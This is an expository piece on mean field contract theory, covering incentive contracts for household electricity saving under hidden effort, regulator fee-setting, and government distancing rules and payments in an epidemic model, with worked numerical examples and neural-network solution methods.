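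The scheme by Yan and colleagues also assumes short-sighted participants but is less vulnerable to manipulation. The regulator already knows the payoffs and works out the target from them, so participants can't change the target by acting differently while the regulator adjusts payments.

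## Electricity contracts when effort is hidden

An electricity company that pays households for savings can't see the effort behind them, so it partly pays for luck, such as a mild winter. Most people dislike uncertain bills and want compensation for the risk, so the company has to compensate them more when it strengthens the incentive. In the main model, the payer is an electricity producer that minimises its own costs. A regulator that cares about households would divide the gains differently.

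### Effort and risk

Suppose a household can save a units of electricity through effort that costs it c × a²/2. The producer sees only

saving = a + luck,

where luck averages zero and has variance s. Each unit saved is worth 1 to the producer. It offers a fixed amount plus a rate k for each unit saved, and the household may refuse.

The household increases its effort until one more unit costs as much as it earns, so a = k/c. A household with risk aversion r would pay r/2 times the variance of its income to get rid of the uncertainty, which comes to r × k² × s/2. The producer has to cover this cost, since the household would otherwise refuse. The total gain to both sides is therefore the value of the saving minus the costs of effort and risk:

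k/c − k²/(2c) − r × k² × s/2.

This is highest when

k = 1 / (1 + r × c × s).

If luck had no effect, the household would receive the full value of each unit. The payment per unit falls as luck matters more, as the household becomes more cautious, or as effort becomes harder and so responds less to pay.

In this example, r = 2 and c = 1. Luck that affects only one household, such as guests or a broken boiler, has a variance of 0.5, and the weather, which affects every household equally, has a variance of 1.5. The household bears both risks, so s = 2 and the best rate is only 0.2.

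### Paying for more than the average

The producer can remove the weather from the payment by paying each household for the difference between its saving and the average saving. In a large population individual luck cancels out, so the average equals average effort plus the effect of the weather, and subtracting it removes the weather. Economists call this relative performance pay. A household still earns k for each extra unit it saves, because it can't move the average by itself. It now bears a variance of only 0.5, and the best rate rises to 0.5.

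| Payment | Rate | Effort | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full value of own saving | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 |
| Best rate on own saving | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| Best rate on saving above the average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| First-best, with visible effort | – | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Paying the full value of each unit is worse than paying nothing, because the risk costs more than the electricity is worth. The comparison raises the gain from a fifth to half of the first-best, and individual luck accounts for the remaining shortfall.

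All households make the same effort, so a household can beat the average only by luck. The producer therefore has to pay each household a fixed 0.25 to cover its effort and risk. If luck follows a normal distribution, about a quarter of households would still owe money, whereas the Japanese rebates could never cost a household anything. If households were paid for their own saving at the best rate, over a third would owe money.

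Relative pay has two other weaknesses. If all households agreed to make no effort, their pay would stay the same and each would avoid an effort cost of 0.125. Ten families in one building might manage such an agreement, though it would be hard for thousands of strangers to arrange. The comparison also works less well when the weather affects homes differently. If a draughty house responds to the weather one and a half times as strongly as the average home, subtracting the average leaves a weather variance of 0.375, and the best rate for that house falls to about 0.36. The producer can avoid this by comparing the house with other draughty houses.

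### A contract for one afternoon

Real contracts cover hours or months, and households can adjust their effort as they go. Élie, Hubert, Mastrolia and Possamaï study such a contract in *Mean-field moral hazard for optimal energy demand response management* (2020). Let X be the difference between a household's power use and its normal level. It changes according to

dX = −α dt + σ√β dW + σ° dW°.

The household chooses α, its effort to use less, and β, which determines how much its use fluctuates. β is 1 if the household makes no effort to keep its use steady, and smaller values mean steadier use. The cost of steadiness grows without limit as β approaches zero. W represents the household's own luck and W° represents the weather, which economists call common noise because everyone shares it. The full model lets the household choose a separate effort for each use of electricity, such as heating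 or laundry.

The producer pays for the contract and for generating the power. Fluctuations in use also cost it money, because power stations can't change their output instantly. Smart meters let the producer base the payment on a household's own use over time and on the distribution of other households' use. It can't base the payment on a particular neighbour's use, because privacy rules restrict it to anonymous or aggregated data.

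### Turning two problems into one

Like any leader in a Stackelberg game, the producer has to predict how people would respond to each contract it might offer. This looks very hard because the payment may depend on the whole history of electricity use, so there are infinitely many contracts to check.

The economist Yuliy Sannikov pioneered a way around this, and Elie, Mastrolia and Possamaï (2018), in *A tale of a Principal and many many Agents*, extended it to very large populations. The idea is to keep track of what the contract promises the household at each moment. In a simple version with no effort to keep use steady, it works as follows:

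1. At any time, the contract gives the household a certain expected utility if it acts in its own interest from then on. Let Y be the value of this promise in money. When the contract ends, Y is simply the payment.
2. Let k be the amount by which Y rises when the household uses one unit less. This is the sensitivity of the promise.
3. The household compares k with the cost of effort, so it chooses a = k/c. The producer can work out the effort from k alone.
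4. For the promise to be accurate, Y has to change by k × saving − k²/(2c) + r × k² × s/2. The second term takes back what the household gains by responding to the incentive, and the third compensates it for risk.
5. The producer starts Y at the lowest value the household will accept and adds up the changes. The final value is the payment.

In the static example with k = 0.2, step 4 gives 0.2 × saving − 0.02 + 0.08. This is the contract in the second row of the table, with a rate of 0.2 and a fixed payment of 0.06.

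The producer now has to choose only k at each moment, which determines both the effort and the payment. This turns the two-level problem into a single control problem whose state consists of the household's use and the promise. In the full model, the producer chooses one rate for the household's own use, one for how much that use fluctuates and one for the use of others. The payment also compensates the household for the comfort it loses by using less.

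Élie and colleagues prove that the producer loses nothing by considering only contracts of this form. They also prove that each such contract leads to exactly one equilibrium, because a household's best effort doesn't depend on what others do. The hardest part of the proof is handling households' control over fluctuations, which earlier models with many people did not allow.

### The best contract

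The solution becomes simple when each kilowatt-hour costs the producer a constant amount D more than it is worth to the household. In this model, a household that lowers its power use keeps it lower until the contract ends. A cut of one kilowatt with h hours left therefore saves h kilowatt-hours, worth D × h. If households can't make their use steadier, the solution by Élie and colleagues reduces to

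k = D × h / (1 + r × c × s),

where s is the variance of the household's own luck alone and c is 1/ρ in their notation. This is the static formula with the value of a saved unit changed from 1 to D × h. The rate is highest at the start because early cuts last longest. If a producer that doesn't mind risk can't compare households, the same formula holds, but s includes the weather.

When households can also keep their use steady, the best contract penalises fluctuations. The main reason is that when effort is hidden, steadier use makes the household's pay less risky, so the producer can set a higher k. The cost of fluctuations to the producer is not the main reason, because with the numbers that Élie and colleagues use, a producer that could see effort wouldn't ask for steadier use at all. If half of the variance comes from the weather, the household cuts its own part of the variance by about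 70% at the start of the contract.

The comparison with others also lets the producer decide how much weather risk to keep. A risk-neutral producer keeps all of it. A producer with risk aversion R passes on the share

R / (R + r)

and compensates households for bearing it. In the main example this is about half. The incentives to save stay the same either way.

A producer that is allowed to write the weather directly into the contract gets the same result without comparing households. The comparison therefore serves only to adjust for the weather, and it is useful when the producer can't measure the influence households share or when rules forbid using it.

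### What the comparison gains

Élie and colleagues take their numbers from earlier research on a pricing trial in London. The contract lasts five and a half hours, and D is 55 pence per kilowatt-hour. They compare their contract with the best one that uses only a household's own consumption.

| Improvement from comparing households | Risk-neutral producer | Risk-averse producer |
|---|---|---|
| Producer's utility | up to 50% | up to 15% |
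| Effort to use less | up to 50% | up to 30% |
| Reduction in the variance of use | up to 4% | up to 3% |

The gains in the first two rows are largest when the weather explains all the variation in use. The closed-form solution for a risk-neutral producer then gives a 44% increase in effort, so "up to 50%" overstates the gain somewhat. In this case the comparison removes all the risk and the contract achieves the first-best. The comparison has no benefit when the weather explains none of the variation.

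The financial gains are small. When the weather explains all the variation, a household saves about 0.29 kilowatt-hours over the afternoon instead of 0.20, and the producer's gain per household rises from a little under 6 pence to about 8 pence. For a million households, the comparison is worth about £24,000 each time. A producer that already has smart meters and software might find this worthwhile, but the gain wouldn't cover much new administration.

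Household effort is also a poor measure of a contract's success. When the producer is very averse to risk, households sometimes make more effort under the older contract than under the new one. Under the older contract, the producer can pass on weather risk only through the payment for a household's own use, so it sets a higher rate than the saving alone would justify. The comparison in the new contract lets the producer handle risk and effort separately, and the producer is never worse off with it, even where effort falls.

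The model may also understate the effect of comparing households with each other, because it assumes they care about the average only insofar as it affects their pay. Élie and colleagues cite a study by Dolan and Metcalfe in which either telling households how their use compared with similar homes' or paying them to save could cut energy use by an average of 7%.

### When a regulator sets the terms

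The producer pays households just enough to make them accept its contract, so they end up no better off than without it. The producer keeps the whole gain, which is 0.25 in the static example.

A regulator that valued a pound to the producer and a pound to a household equally would choose the same rate. In this model a household's attitude to risk doesn't depend on its wealth, so the regulator could give each household a lump sum without changing its effort. The rate would change if the regulator also counted harm to others. For example, if each kilowatt-hour did 10 pence of climate damage, D would rise from 55 to 65 pence and the rate would rise by about 18%.

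Real regulators often can't choose a lump sum for each household, and they have other goals to meet. Bichuch, Dayanikli and Lauriere (2025), in *A Stackelberg Mean Field Game for Green Regulator*, study a regulator that sets the fees for distributing electricity. It maximises consumers' total welfare while ensuring that electricity producers stay solvent and the country meets its renewable energy targets. Consumers respond by choosing how much to invest in solar panels, which replace some of the power they would otherwise buy. Their demand varies randomly around a long-run average.

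Bichuch and colleagues first find a formula that approximates each consumer's best investment when the population is very large. They then use it to calculate the best fees and examine how these vary with market conditions. This is the same order as in the producer's problem, but the fee is uniform and works by changing investment rather than hidden effort. Households also can't refuse the fee, although they can avoid part of it by generating their own power.

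A small example shows why the goals conflict. Suppose 1,000 households each buy 10 kilowatt-hours a day, and a fee of 10 pence per kilowatt-hour raises the £1,000 a day needed to keep the suppliers solvent. If 300 households install panels and buy half as much, sales fall to 8,500 kilowatt-hours and the fee has to rise to 11.8 pence. A household with panels then pays 59 pence a day in fees, and one without pays £1.18. The higher fee encourages more people to install panels, which helps meet the renewable target but shifts more of the cost onto tenants and others who can't install them. To find the fee that meets both conditions at the least cost to consumers, the regulator has to predict how many panels people will install at each fee level.

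*Mean Field Games for Renewable Energy Development* (2026) studies a social planner that considers energy supply and demand and tries to influence a very large number of renewable energy producers. The equilibrium has no simple formula, so the paper approximates it with neural networks.

### People with unequal influence

So far every household has been alike, and none has affected what another uses. In reality some households influence many others, since neighbours may copy one that saves energy. *Contracting a crowd of heterogeneous agents* (Alonso Alvarez, Bayraktar and Ekren, 2025) studies how such connections change the best contract.

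Each person in their model works on a project with value X. Apart from luck, the value of person i's project grows at the rate

effort of i + average over all j of G(i,j) × X(j),

where G(i,j) measures how strongly person j's project helps person i's. The payer sees the projects but not the effort, and wants the highest average final value after payments. The promised-utility method again gives the best rate for each person. It equals everything that one more unit in that person's project adds to the final value of all projects. The rate therefore includes the externality, like a Pigouvian tax with the sign reversed.

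One of their examples has a simple solution. Suppose person i helps everyone else equally, with strength g(i). The best rate with h units of time left is e^(g(i) × h). For a contract that lasts one unit of time, this gives:

| Influence g | Rate at the start | Rate at the end | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 1 | 1.60 |

Influence matters most at the start, when a better project still has time to help others. Influential people earn more, but the extra pay only compensates them exactly for their extra effort, so, like the households in the producer's contract, they end up no better off than if they had refused.

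Alonso Alvarez and colleagues prove more generally that if connections never do harm and one person helps everybody at least as much as another does, the first person should get at least as strong an incentive at every moment. Being easily influenced doesn't have the same effect. In a second example, everyone has the same influence but some people are more affected by others, and the best contract gives everyone the same rate.

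The payer has to know who influences whom, which would be hard for an electricity company to find out. Small mistakes do limited damage, because the optimal efforts change at most in proportion to the largest error in G. If the payer thinks someone's influence is 1.1 when it is 1, it sets the starting rate at 3.00 instead of 2.72.

A more serious limitation is that people in this model don't mind risk, so the payer can give each person the full value of their contribution, and hidden effort costs the payer nothing. If people were risk-averse, the static formula suggests that influence would still raise the rate, but from a lower level. The best rate would be m / (1 + r × c × s), where m is the value of a unit saved by one household, including its effect on others.

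### Infinite models and real towns

All these contracts assume an infinitely large population. In a real town, the average still contains some individual luck. If the producer in the static example compares each household with ten others, the household bears a variance of 0.55 instead of 0.5, and the best rate falls from 0.5 to 0.476. A producer that keeps the rate at 0.5 achieves a total gain of 0.2375, compared with 0.2381 at the best rate. It also has to raise the fixed payment by 0.0125, because households would otherwise refuse the riskier contract.

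Proving this for contracts that run over time is much harder. Elie and colleagues (2018) showed that the best contract for a finite group approaches the one for an infinite population, but only in their worked examples. Djete's *Stackelberg Mean Field Games* (2023) gives a far more general proof, which allows for common noise. As the group grows, the payer's problem approaches the infinite-population problem, and a contract based on the infinite-population solution becomes nearly optimal. Djete also shows that the payer loses little by using only the overall distribution of results, without tracking who achieved which.

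The theorem requires the payment to have two separate parts, one based on a person's own result and one based on everybody else's. It also assumes that people can't control how much their results fluctuate, so it doesn't cover the electricity contract by Élie and colleagues. Their contract probably works well in a large city, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Alonso Alvarez and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the payer offers N people the contract designed for an infinite population, everyone is willing to accept it and there is exactly one Nash equilibrium. The payer's average result per person is within C/N of the best possible, where C doesn't depend on N. With ten times as many people, the limit on the loss per person is a tenth as large. The theorem gives no value for C, so we can't tell from it whether a hundred people are enough.

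The proof requires the strength of connections to vary smoothly from person to person, apart from jumps between a fixed number of groups. It also assumes that one person's effect on any other shrinks as 1/N, where N is the population size. This fits neighbours who copy what most people around them do, but not a town where everyone copies the mayor, however large the town is.

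## Distancing rules and payments in an epidemic

In an epidemic, a person's hidden effort affects whether others fall ill, whereas the household's effort in the electricity contract affected only its own bill and the producer's costs. The regulator is a government that knows who is infected but can't check how carefully each person keeps their distance. In *Optimal incentives to mitigate epidemics*, Aurell, Carmona and colleagues (2020) let this government set rules about contact and make a payment at the end. The government minimises a total cost made up of infections, the strictness of its rules and the money it pays out.

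### Contact and infection

Each person in the model is susceptible, infected or recovered. The shares of the population in these states are p(S), p(I) and p(R). Everyone chooses a contact level α between 0, which means meeting nobody, and 1, which means normal life. A susceptible person becomes infected at the rate

β × α × p(I) × (average contact level of infected people),

where β is the infection rate when everyone lives normally and everyone else is infected. The contact levels multiply because a meeting takes two people. If susceptible and infected people both halve their contact, the infection rate falls to a quarter. Infected people recover at a rate γ, and recovered people may lose their immunity at a rate η.

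The ratio β/γ is the basic reproduction number, the number of people one infected person would infect if everybody else were susceptible and lived normally. Aurell and colleagues use 2.5, an estimate for COVID-19 from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They also assume that people recover after ten days on average, so γ is 0.1 a day and β is 0.25.

### What people and the government minimise

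The government announces a recommended contact level for each state of health, λ(S), λ(I) and λ(R), which can change from day to day. A person's daily cost is then

| State | Daily cost |
|---|---|
| Susceptible | (c/2) × (λ(S) − α)² |
| Infected | ½ × (λ(I) − α)² + k |
| Recovered | ½ × (λ(R) − α)² |

The constant k is the burden of a day's illness, and c measures how much it costs a susceptible person to depart from the recommendation. People minimise their expected total cost minus the final payment.

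The squared terms penalise departures from the recommendation in either direction. When the recommendation is normal life, the penalty falls on people who stay at home, so it can represent missed work and social contact. During a lockdown, it falls on people who go out. The model therefore assumes that people lose nothing by obeying a lockdown, which is its least realistic feature.

The burden of a lockdown appears only in the government's daily cost,

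w × p(I)² + sum over states of (b/2) × (λ − advised level)²,

to which the government adds the final payments. The advised levels come from health authorities, and b is a weight that differs between states of health. Squaring p(I) means that doubling the number of infected people quadruples this part of the cost, which suits a disease that can fill hospitals. The penalties bring the government no revenue, so they are a real loss here and not a transfer like a toll.

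The policy must also satisfy a participation constraint. The population rejects the policy if the average person's expected cost is above a certain threshold. By accepting it, the population agrees to the penalties but does not promise to follow the recommendations. Since the population decides as a whole, someone who is already infected on the first day may be worse off under a policy that is acceptable on average.

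People's choices then form a Nash equilibrium, in which each person's contact level is their best response to the epidemic that everybody's contact levels produce.

### Why people obey, and a little more

An infected person's contact has no effect on their own recovery, so they minimise the penalty by choosing exactly λ(I). Recovered people choose λ(R) for the same reason. A susceptible person also has an illness to avoid. If u(S) and u(I) are the expected future costs of a susceptible and an infected person, and there is no final payment, the best choice is

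α = λ(S) − (β/c) × λ(I) × p(I) × (u(I) − u(S)).

Susceptible people are therefore at least as careful as the government asks, as long as falling ill makes their future worse. In Aurell and colleagues' equations, nobody is less careful than the government recommends, although they write that people tend to "cheat" in this way.

More infections have two opposite effects on caution. They raise p(I), which makes each meeting more dangerous. But they also make a person more likely to catch the disease later anyway, which brings u(S) closer to u(I) and reduces the benefit of being careful today.

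Infected people follow the distancing rule perfectly only because the model gives them no cost for losing normal contact. If they also had a cost of ½ × (1 − α)², where α is their contact level and 1 is normal, a person told to keep to 0.6 would choose 0.8, halfway between the rule and normal life.

### Solving for a fixed policy

People can't work out how careful to be without knowing how the epidemic will develop, and its development depends on how careful they are. The population's health follows from the first day forwards:

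daily change in p(S) = −β × α × λ(I) × p(S) × p(I) + η × p(R),

daily change in p(I) = β × α × λ(I) × p(S) × p(I) − γ × p(I).

Expected costs follow from the last day backwards, because on that day no future costs remain. One day earlier, u(S) is higher by

(c/2) × (λ(S) − α)² + β × α × λ(I) × p(I) × (u(I) − u(S)),

which is today's penalty plus the risk of infection today multiplied by what infection costs. (One term of the printed equation for u(S) contains p(S) where p(I) belongs.) Aurell and colleagues solve the two sets of equations in turn:

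1. Guess a path for u(S) and u(I).
2. Calculate the contact levels and the epidemic that follow from it, going forwards.
3. Calculate new expected costs from that epidemic, going backwards.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the paths stop changing.

When k is 1 and nobody can catch the disease twice, u(I) is 10 × (1 − e^(−days left/10)). The loss from infection is 9.9 at the start of a 50-day period but only 6.3 with ten days left, because the model excludes illness after the last day.

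### Early and late lockdowns

Aurell and colleagues compare four 50-day runs, each with 10% of people infected at the start, no reinfection and no final payment. They set c to 10 and k to 1.

- Free spread: everyone keeps their contact at 1, whatever the risk.
- No lockdown: the government recommends 1 to everybody, and people choose for themselves.
- Late lockdown: it recommends 0.7 to susceptible and 0.6 to infected people during the last ten days, and 1 and 0.9 before that.
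- Early lockdown: it recommends 0.7 and 0.6 during the first ten days, and 1 and 0.9 afterwards.

They report fewer infections in each run than in the one before. The early lockdown avoids the peak that the other runs have at about day 15, but another peak follows at about day 28. The early lockdown also leads to the fewest infections in total, so they conclude that early action works better.

The reason for the later peak is simple. Infections grow whenever

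2.5 × α × λ(I) × p(S) > 1.

During the early lockdown, the left-hand side starts at 2.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.945, so infections slowly fall. When the lockdown ends, about 81% of people are still susceptible. The left-hand side jumps to about 1.8 and infections rise quickly.

People's own caution has little effect in these runs. The formula for α implies that susceptible people never reduce their contact more than 7% below the recommended level, and a rough calculation suggests a maximum of about 3%. When the government recommends normal life, halving contact would cost a susceptible person 1.25 a day, while being ill costs only 1. The "no lockdown" run is therefore almost the same as letting the disease spread freely.

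One can therefore check the comparison by putting the recommendations directly into the infection equations and ignoring the extra caution. The final column assumes that the recommendations outside the lockdown continue after day 50. The second row, which is not one of the four runs, shows the effect of recommending 0.9 to infected people throughout.

| Policy | Highest share infected at once | Day of the peak | Ever infected by day 50 | Ever infected in the end |
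|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free spread | 28% | 16 | 89% | 91% |
| 0.9 for infected people, no lockdown | 24% | 17 | 85% | 87% |
| Late lockdown | 24% | 17 | 84% | 86% |
| Early lockdown | 19% | 28 | 79% | 85% |

Most of the late lockdown's advantage over free spread comes from the milder rule for infected people in the first 40 days, because few people are left to protect by the time the lockdown begins.

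The early lockdown's advantage in total infections also depends mostly on when they are counted. By day 50 it has prevented about five percentage points more infections than the late one, but in the end the difference is only about one point. Its lasting benefit is a lower peak, 19% instead of 24%. Acting early makes sense if hospitals are short of beds, or if a vaccine might arrive before the postponed infections occur, although the model doesn't include vaccines.

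### The best rules and the best payment

In the next experiment, the government chooses its policy for a 30-day epidemic. Health authorities advise a contact level of 1 for susceptible people and 0.7 for infected people. The weight b on departures from this advice is 0.2 for susceptible people and 1 for infected people, so the government's penalty for the same departure is five times as large for infected people. The average person's expected cost must be at most zero, so the payment must offset their losses from the epidemic and the rules.

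Aurell and colleagues reduce this to another pair of forward and backward equations. If v is the cost to society of one more infection, including the infections it leads to, their conditions for the best recommendations come to

λ(S) = 1 − 5 × v × β × λ(I) × p(I) × p(S),

λ(I) = 0.7 − v × β × α × p(I) × p(S).

For example, if v is 4 when 10% of people are infected and 90% are susceptible, the government recommends a contact level of 0.71 to susceptible people and 0.64 to infected people. It departs further from the advice where the penalty for doing so is smaller. Susceptible people choose 0.707, just below the recommendation, consistent with the finding that people follow the optimal policy closely.

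The final payment depends on a person's health record and not on their contact. It refunds the person's costs, including those of being ill, and grows for as long as they stay susceptible. At the moment of infection it drops by

c × (λ(S) − α) / (β × λ(I) × p(I)).

The optimal drop is 4 with the numbers above, and it equals v in general. The best payment therefore combines a Pigouvian tax on becoming infected with full insurance against the illness itself.

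Taxing people who fall ill costs the government nothing in this model, because people don't mind risk and the payment compensates them on average. If they disliked risk, the government would choose a smaller tax, just as the electricity producer sets a lower rate for cautious households. In practice, the tax would also give people a reason not to get tested, since they would lose money by testing positive.

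As with the lump sum in the electricity contract, the threshold of acceptance affects only how much the government pays, not the rules it chooses.

### More states of health, and two cities

The five-state version adds people who are infected but not yet infectious, and people who have died. The government also tries to minimise the number of people dead at the end of the 30 days, and individuals have a cost of 20 for each day they are dead. The optimal policy flattens the infection curve compared with free spread. When susceptible people don't feel safe at the recommended level of contact, they choose a lower one. Aurell and colleagues conclude that a government shouldn't plan on people following its recommendations exactly.

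The experiment compares the optimal policy only with a case in which people take no precautions, so it can't separate the effect of the government's policy from the effect of people's own fear. That fear is also stronger than the paper's 1% mortality rate suggests, because the rate is per day. With a recovery rate of 10% a day, about one infected person in eleven eventually dies.

An earlier model shows that a government may want people to move around more. *Finite-State Contract Theory with a Principal and a Field of Agents* (Carmona and Wang, 2018) models two cities, A and B. City A has better health care, so people there recover faster and are less likely to catch the disease. People choose how much effort to put into moving to the other city, and moving is harder for the infected.

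Without a government, the cost of moving keeps many infected people in B. The optimal payments encourage them to go to A, where infections rise and then die down. Total infections are clearly lower than without the payments, but everybody ends up in A. When Carmona and Wang add a cost for changes in A's population, the payments also encourage healthy people in A to move to B. The population is then better balanced between the cities, and infections stay under control.

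### Computing a policy with simulated people

Explicit conditions like those for λ(S) and λ(I) exist only for simple models, and finding the equilibrium separately for every possible policy would take far too long. Aurell and colleagues therefore use the promised-utility method from the electricity case. The government chooses the recommendations, an initial promise to each person and the amount by which the promise changes when that person's health changes. A neural network, which is a flexible function with many adjustable numbers, represents each of these three choices. The computation then works as follows:

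1. Simulate a group of people whose health changes at random, at rates that depend on contact and infections in the group.
2. Update each person's promise until the period ends.
3. Calculate the government's cost for the whole group.
4. Work out how a small change in each adjustable number would affect this cost, and move all the numbers a little in the direction that lowers it.
5. Repeat with a new group.

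In the three-state model, the cost came very close to the known optimum, but the recommendations matched the optimal ones only on average over time. A government that used the method would lose little, but it shouldn't rely much on the exact timing of the rules the method produces.

The method depends on a final payment that can equal whatever value the promise ends at. If a government can make rules but has no money to pay anyone, the promise must end at exactly zero, and most choices of the initial promise and its changes will not produce that result.

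Dayanıklı and Laurière (2023), in *A Machine Learning Method for Stackelberg Mean Field Games*, solve this by adding a penalty for missing. They minimise

regulator's cost + ν × average of (final promise − required final value)².

If the second part is zero, people's behaviour in the simulation is a true equilibrium. The regulator's problem and the population's problem are now a single problem, which the same kind of neural networks can solve. With ν = 100, a typical miss of 0.1 adds 1 to the total. Such a miss therefore lowers the total if it reduces the regulator's apparent cost by more than 1, and the resulting policy then relies on people behaving slightly against their own interest. Dayanıklı and Laurière prove that this reliance disappears in the limit as ν grows.

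They also prove an upper bound on the error from simulating N people instead of infinitely many. When each person's state is described by only a few numbers, the bound shrinks like N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many people. The constant in the bound depends on ν, so a stricter penalty may require a larger simulation. The proofs cover only states that vary continuously, such as a bank's cash reserves, although the method can also handle jumps, such as from healthy to ill.

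The researchers tested the method on contracts whose exact solutions were known from earlier research. In one of these, people work on projects that grow by themselves, so early effort is worth more. The optimal effort starts at about 2.2 and falls to 1, and the computed effort followed it closely.

### From infinite populations back to finite ones

Corecco, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation*, approach the same two-level problem differently. For a given policy, they simulate several hundred steps in which players shift towards actions with higher payoffs, until the population is close to an equilibrium. They then work backwards through these steps to calculate how a small change in the policy would have changed the outcome, and adjust the policy accordingly. Storing every intermediate result would take a lot of memory,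 so the method stores only some of them and recomputes the rest. In one test with 25 rounds of play, this cut memory use from about 17,000 to 826 mebibytes and took about the same time.

They also prove bounds on how well a policy designed for an infinite population works with N players. If everyone uses a strategy that is an equilibrium in the infinite population, nobody can gain more than a constant divided by √N by switching strategies, and the designer's result falls short of the prediction by at most another constant divided by √N. With a hundred times as many players, both bounds are a tenth as large. The proof requires payoffs and transitions between states to vary smoothly with the policy and the population, and chance to affect each player independently.

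The square root comes from random variation. If each person has a 10% chance of being infected, the share infected typically differs from 10% by about 3 percentage points in a town of 100 and about 0.3 points in a town of 10,000.

An epidemic model with daily steps, a short list of contact levels and no final payment would meet these conditions, although Corecco and colleagues don't test one. The theorem would give little information about how an outbreak begins. With a reproduction number of 2.5, an outbreak that starts with one case has a 40% chance of dying out by itself, because that person or the few they infect may recover before passing the disease on. Aurell and colleagues avoid this stage by starting with 10% of the population infected.

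In one experiment by Corecco and colleagues, people walk along a beach towards a bar in the middle but dislike crowds, and the method learns a price for each spot that reduces crowding. In another, a seller holds an auction over four or five rounds, and a neural network with about 200,000 adjustable numbers sets how much to sell in each round and what the winners pay.

Auctions break the smoothness condition, since a slightly higher bid can turn a loser into a winner. Corecco and colleagues prove the same 1/√N rate for auctions separately, for strategies that avoid certain exact ties. The auctions their method found earned much more than ones in which the highest bidders win and pay what they bid. With about 100 bidders, revenue was already very close to the prediction for infinitely many. The experiments show that the method can find a good policy for whatever goal its user chooses, but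 they don't show that bidders are better off, because revenue is not social welfare.

### A plan the government may want to abandon

The optimal policy in the epidemic model is a plan for the whole period, announced on the first day. People's caution today depends on what they expect to happen later, so the plan works only if they believe the regulator will follow it.

Suppose infection costs 10, a fifth of the population is infected and, as in the four runs, c is 10. If people think they have an 80% chance of catching the disease later anyway, u(S) is about 8, and they cut their contact by 0.01. Now the government promises strict rules for next month that will reduce this chance to 30%. This makes avoiding infection today more worthwhile, so people cut their contact by 0.035 instead. By next month, the promise has already had this effect. The government still dislikes strict rules, so it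 will want to make them milder than it promised. If people foresee this, they will be less careful today.

Nuño (2017), in *Optimal Social Policies in Mean Field Games*, analyses this difficulty for a government that sets policy for a whole economy. When the government can commit to a policy path, economists call its task the Ramsey problem. The solution tracks how much each earlier promise constrains the government now. The policy is time-inconsistent, meaning a government free to choose again later would choose a different one.

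Without commitment, the government sets policy at each moment based on the current state of the population, and people expect it to. Nuño finds that the equations are the same as with commitment, except that the value of keeping promises is zero. He describes his proofs as informal.

A government that can commit to a policy does at least as well, judged from the first day, as one that can't, since it could always announce the path it would have followed anyway. But a government that later discovers the disease is more infectious than it thought should change course. It can keep some of the benefits of both commitment and flexibility by committing to a rule instead of fixed dates, for example a lockdown that lasts until fewer than 2% of people are infected.

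In the model by Aurell and colleagues, the final payment already gives people the right reason to be careful, so the government has nothing to gain by changing the rules later, provided that it still pays what it owes. It is tempted instead to withhold the payment, because by the last day all the contact has taken place and the money can no longer prevent infections. A law that fixes the payment in advance would help, as would a government's wish to be believed in the next epidemic.

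### What the government has to know

The recommendations differ by state of health, so the government and the people themselves must know who is infected. During the early lockdown, infections fall because the growth figure is 0.945, which is below 1. If half of the infected people don't know they are ill and keep to 0.7 instead of 0.6, the figure rises to 1.02 and infections grow.

The model is less clear about who observes contact. The government can calculate the final payment from health records alone, but the daily penalties depend on each person's exact contact level. If the penalties are fines, someone has to monitor that level. If they stand for social pressure or conscience, the government can't simply set their strength.

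The government also has to know how the disease spreads. If the reproduction number were 3 instead of 2.5, the growth figure during the early lockdown would be 1.13, and infections would rise from the first day. A regulator that taxes wood smoke can correct such a mistake the next winter, but a government has little time to learn from its first attempt in an epidemic that peaks after two to four weeks.

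Finally, the model allows only policies that lead to exactly one equilibrium. Aurell and colleagues assume that such policies exist without proving it for the epidemic. Dayanıklı and Laurière list conditions that guarantee a single equilibrium, but the simplest version of these conditions requires that a person's state not depend directly on the rest of the population, and infection does. A second equilibrium is conceivable because people who expect everyone to catch the disease have little reason to be careful, and their carelessness can help make that expectation come true.
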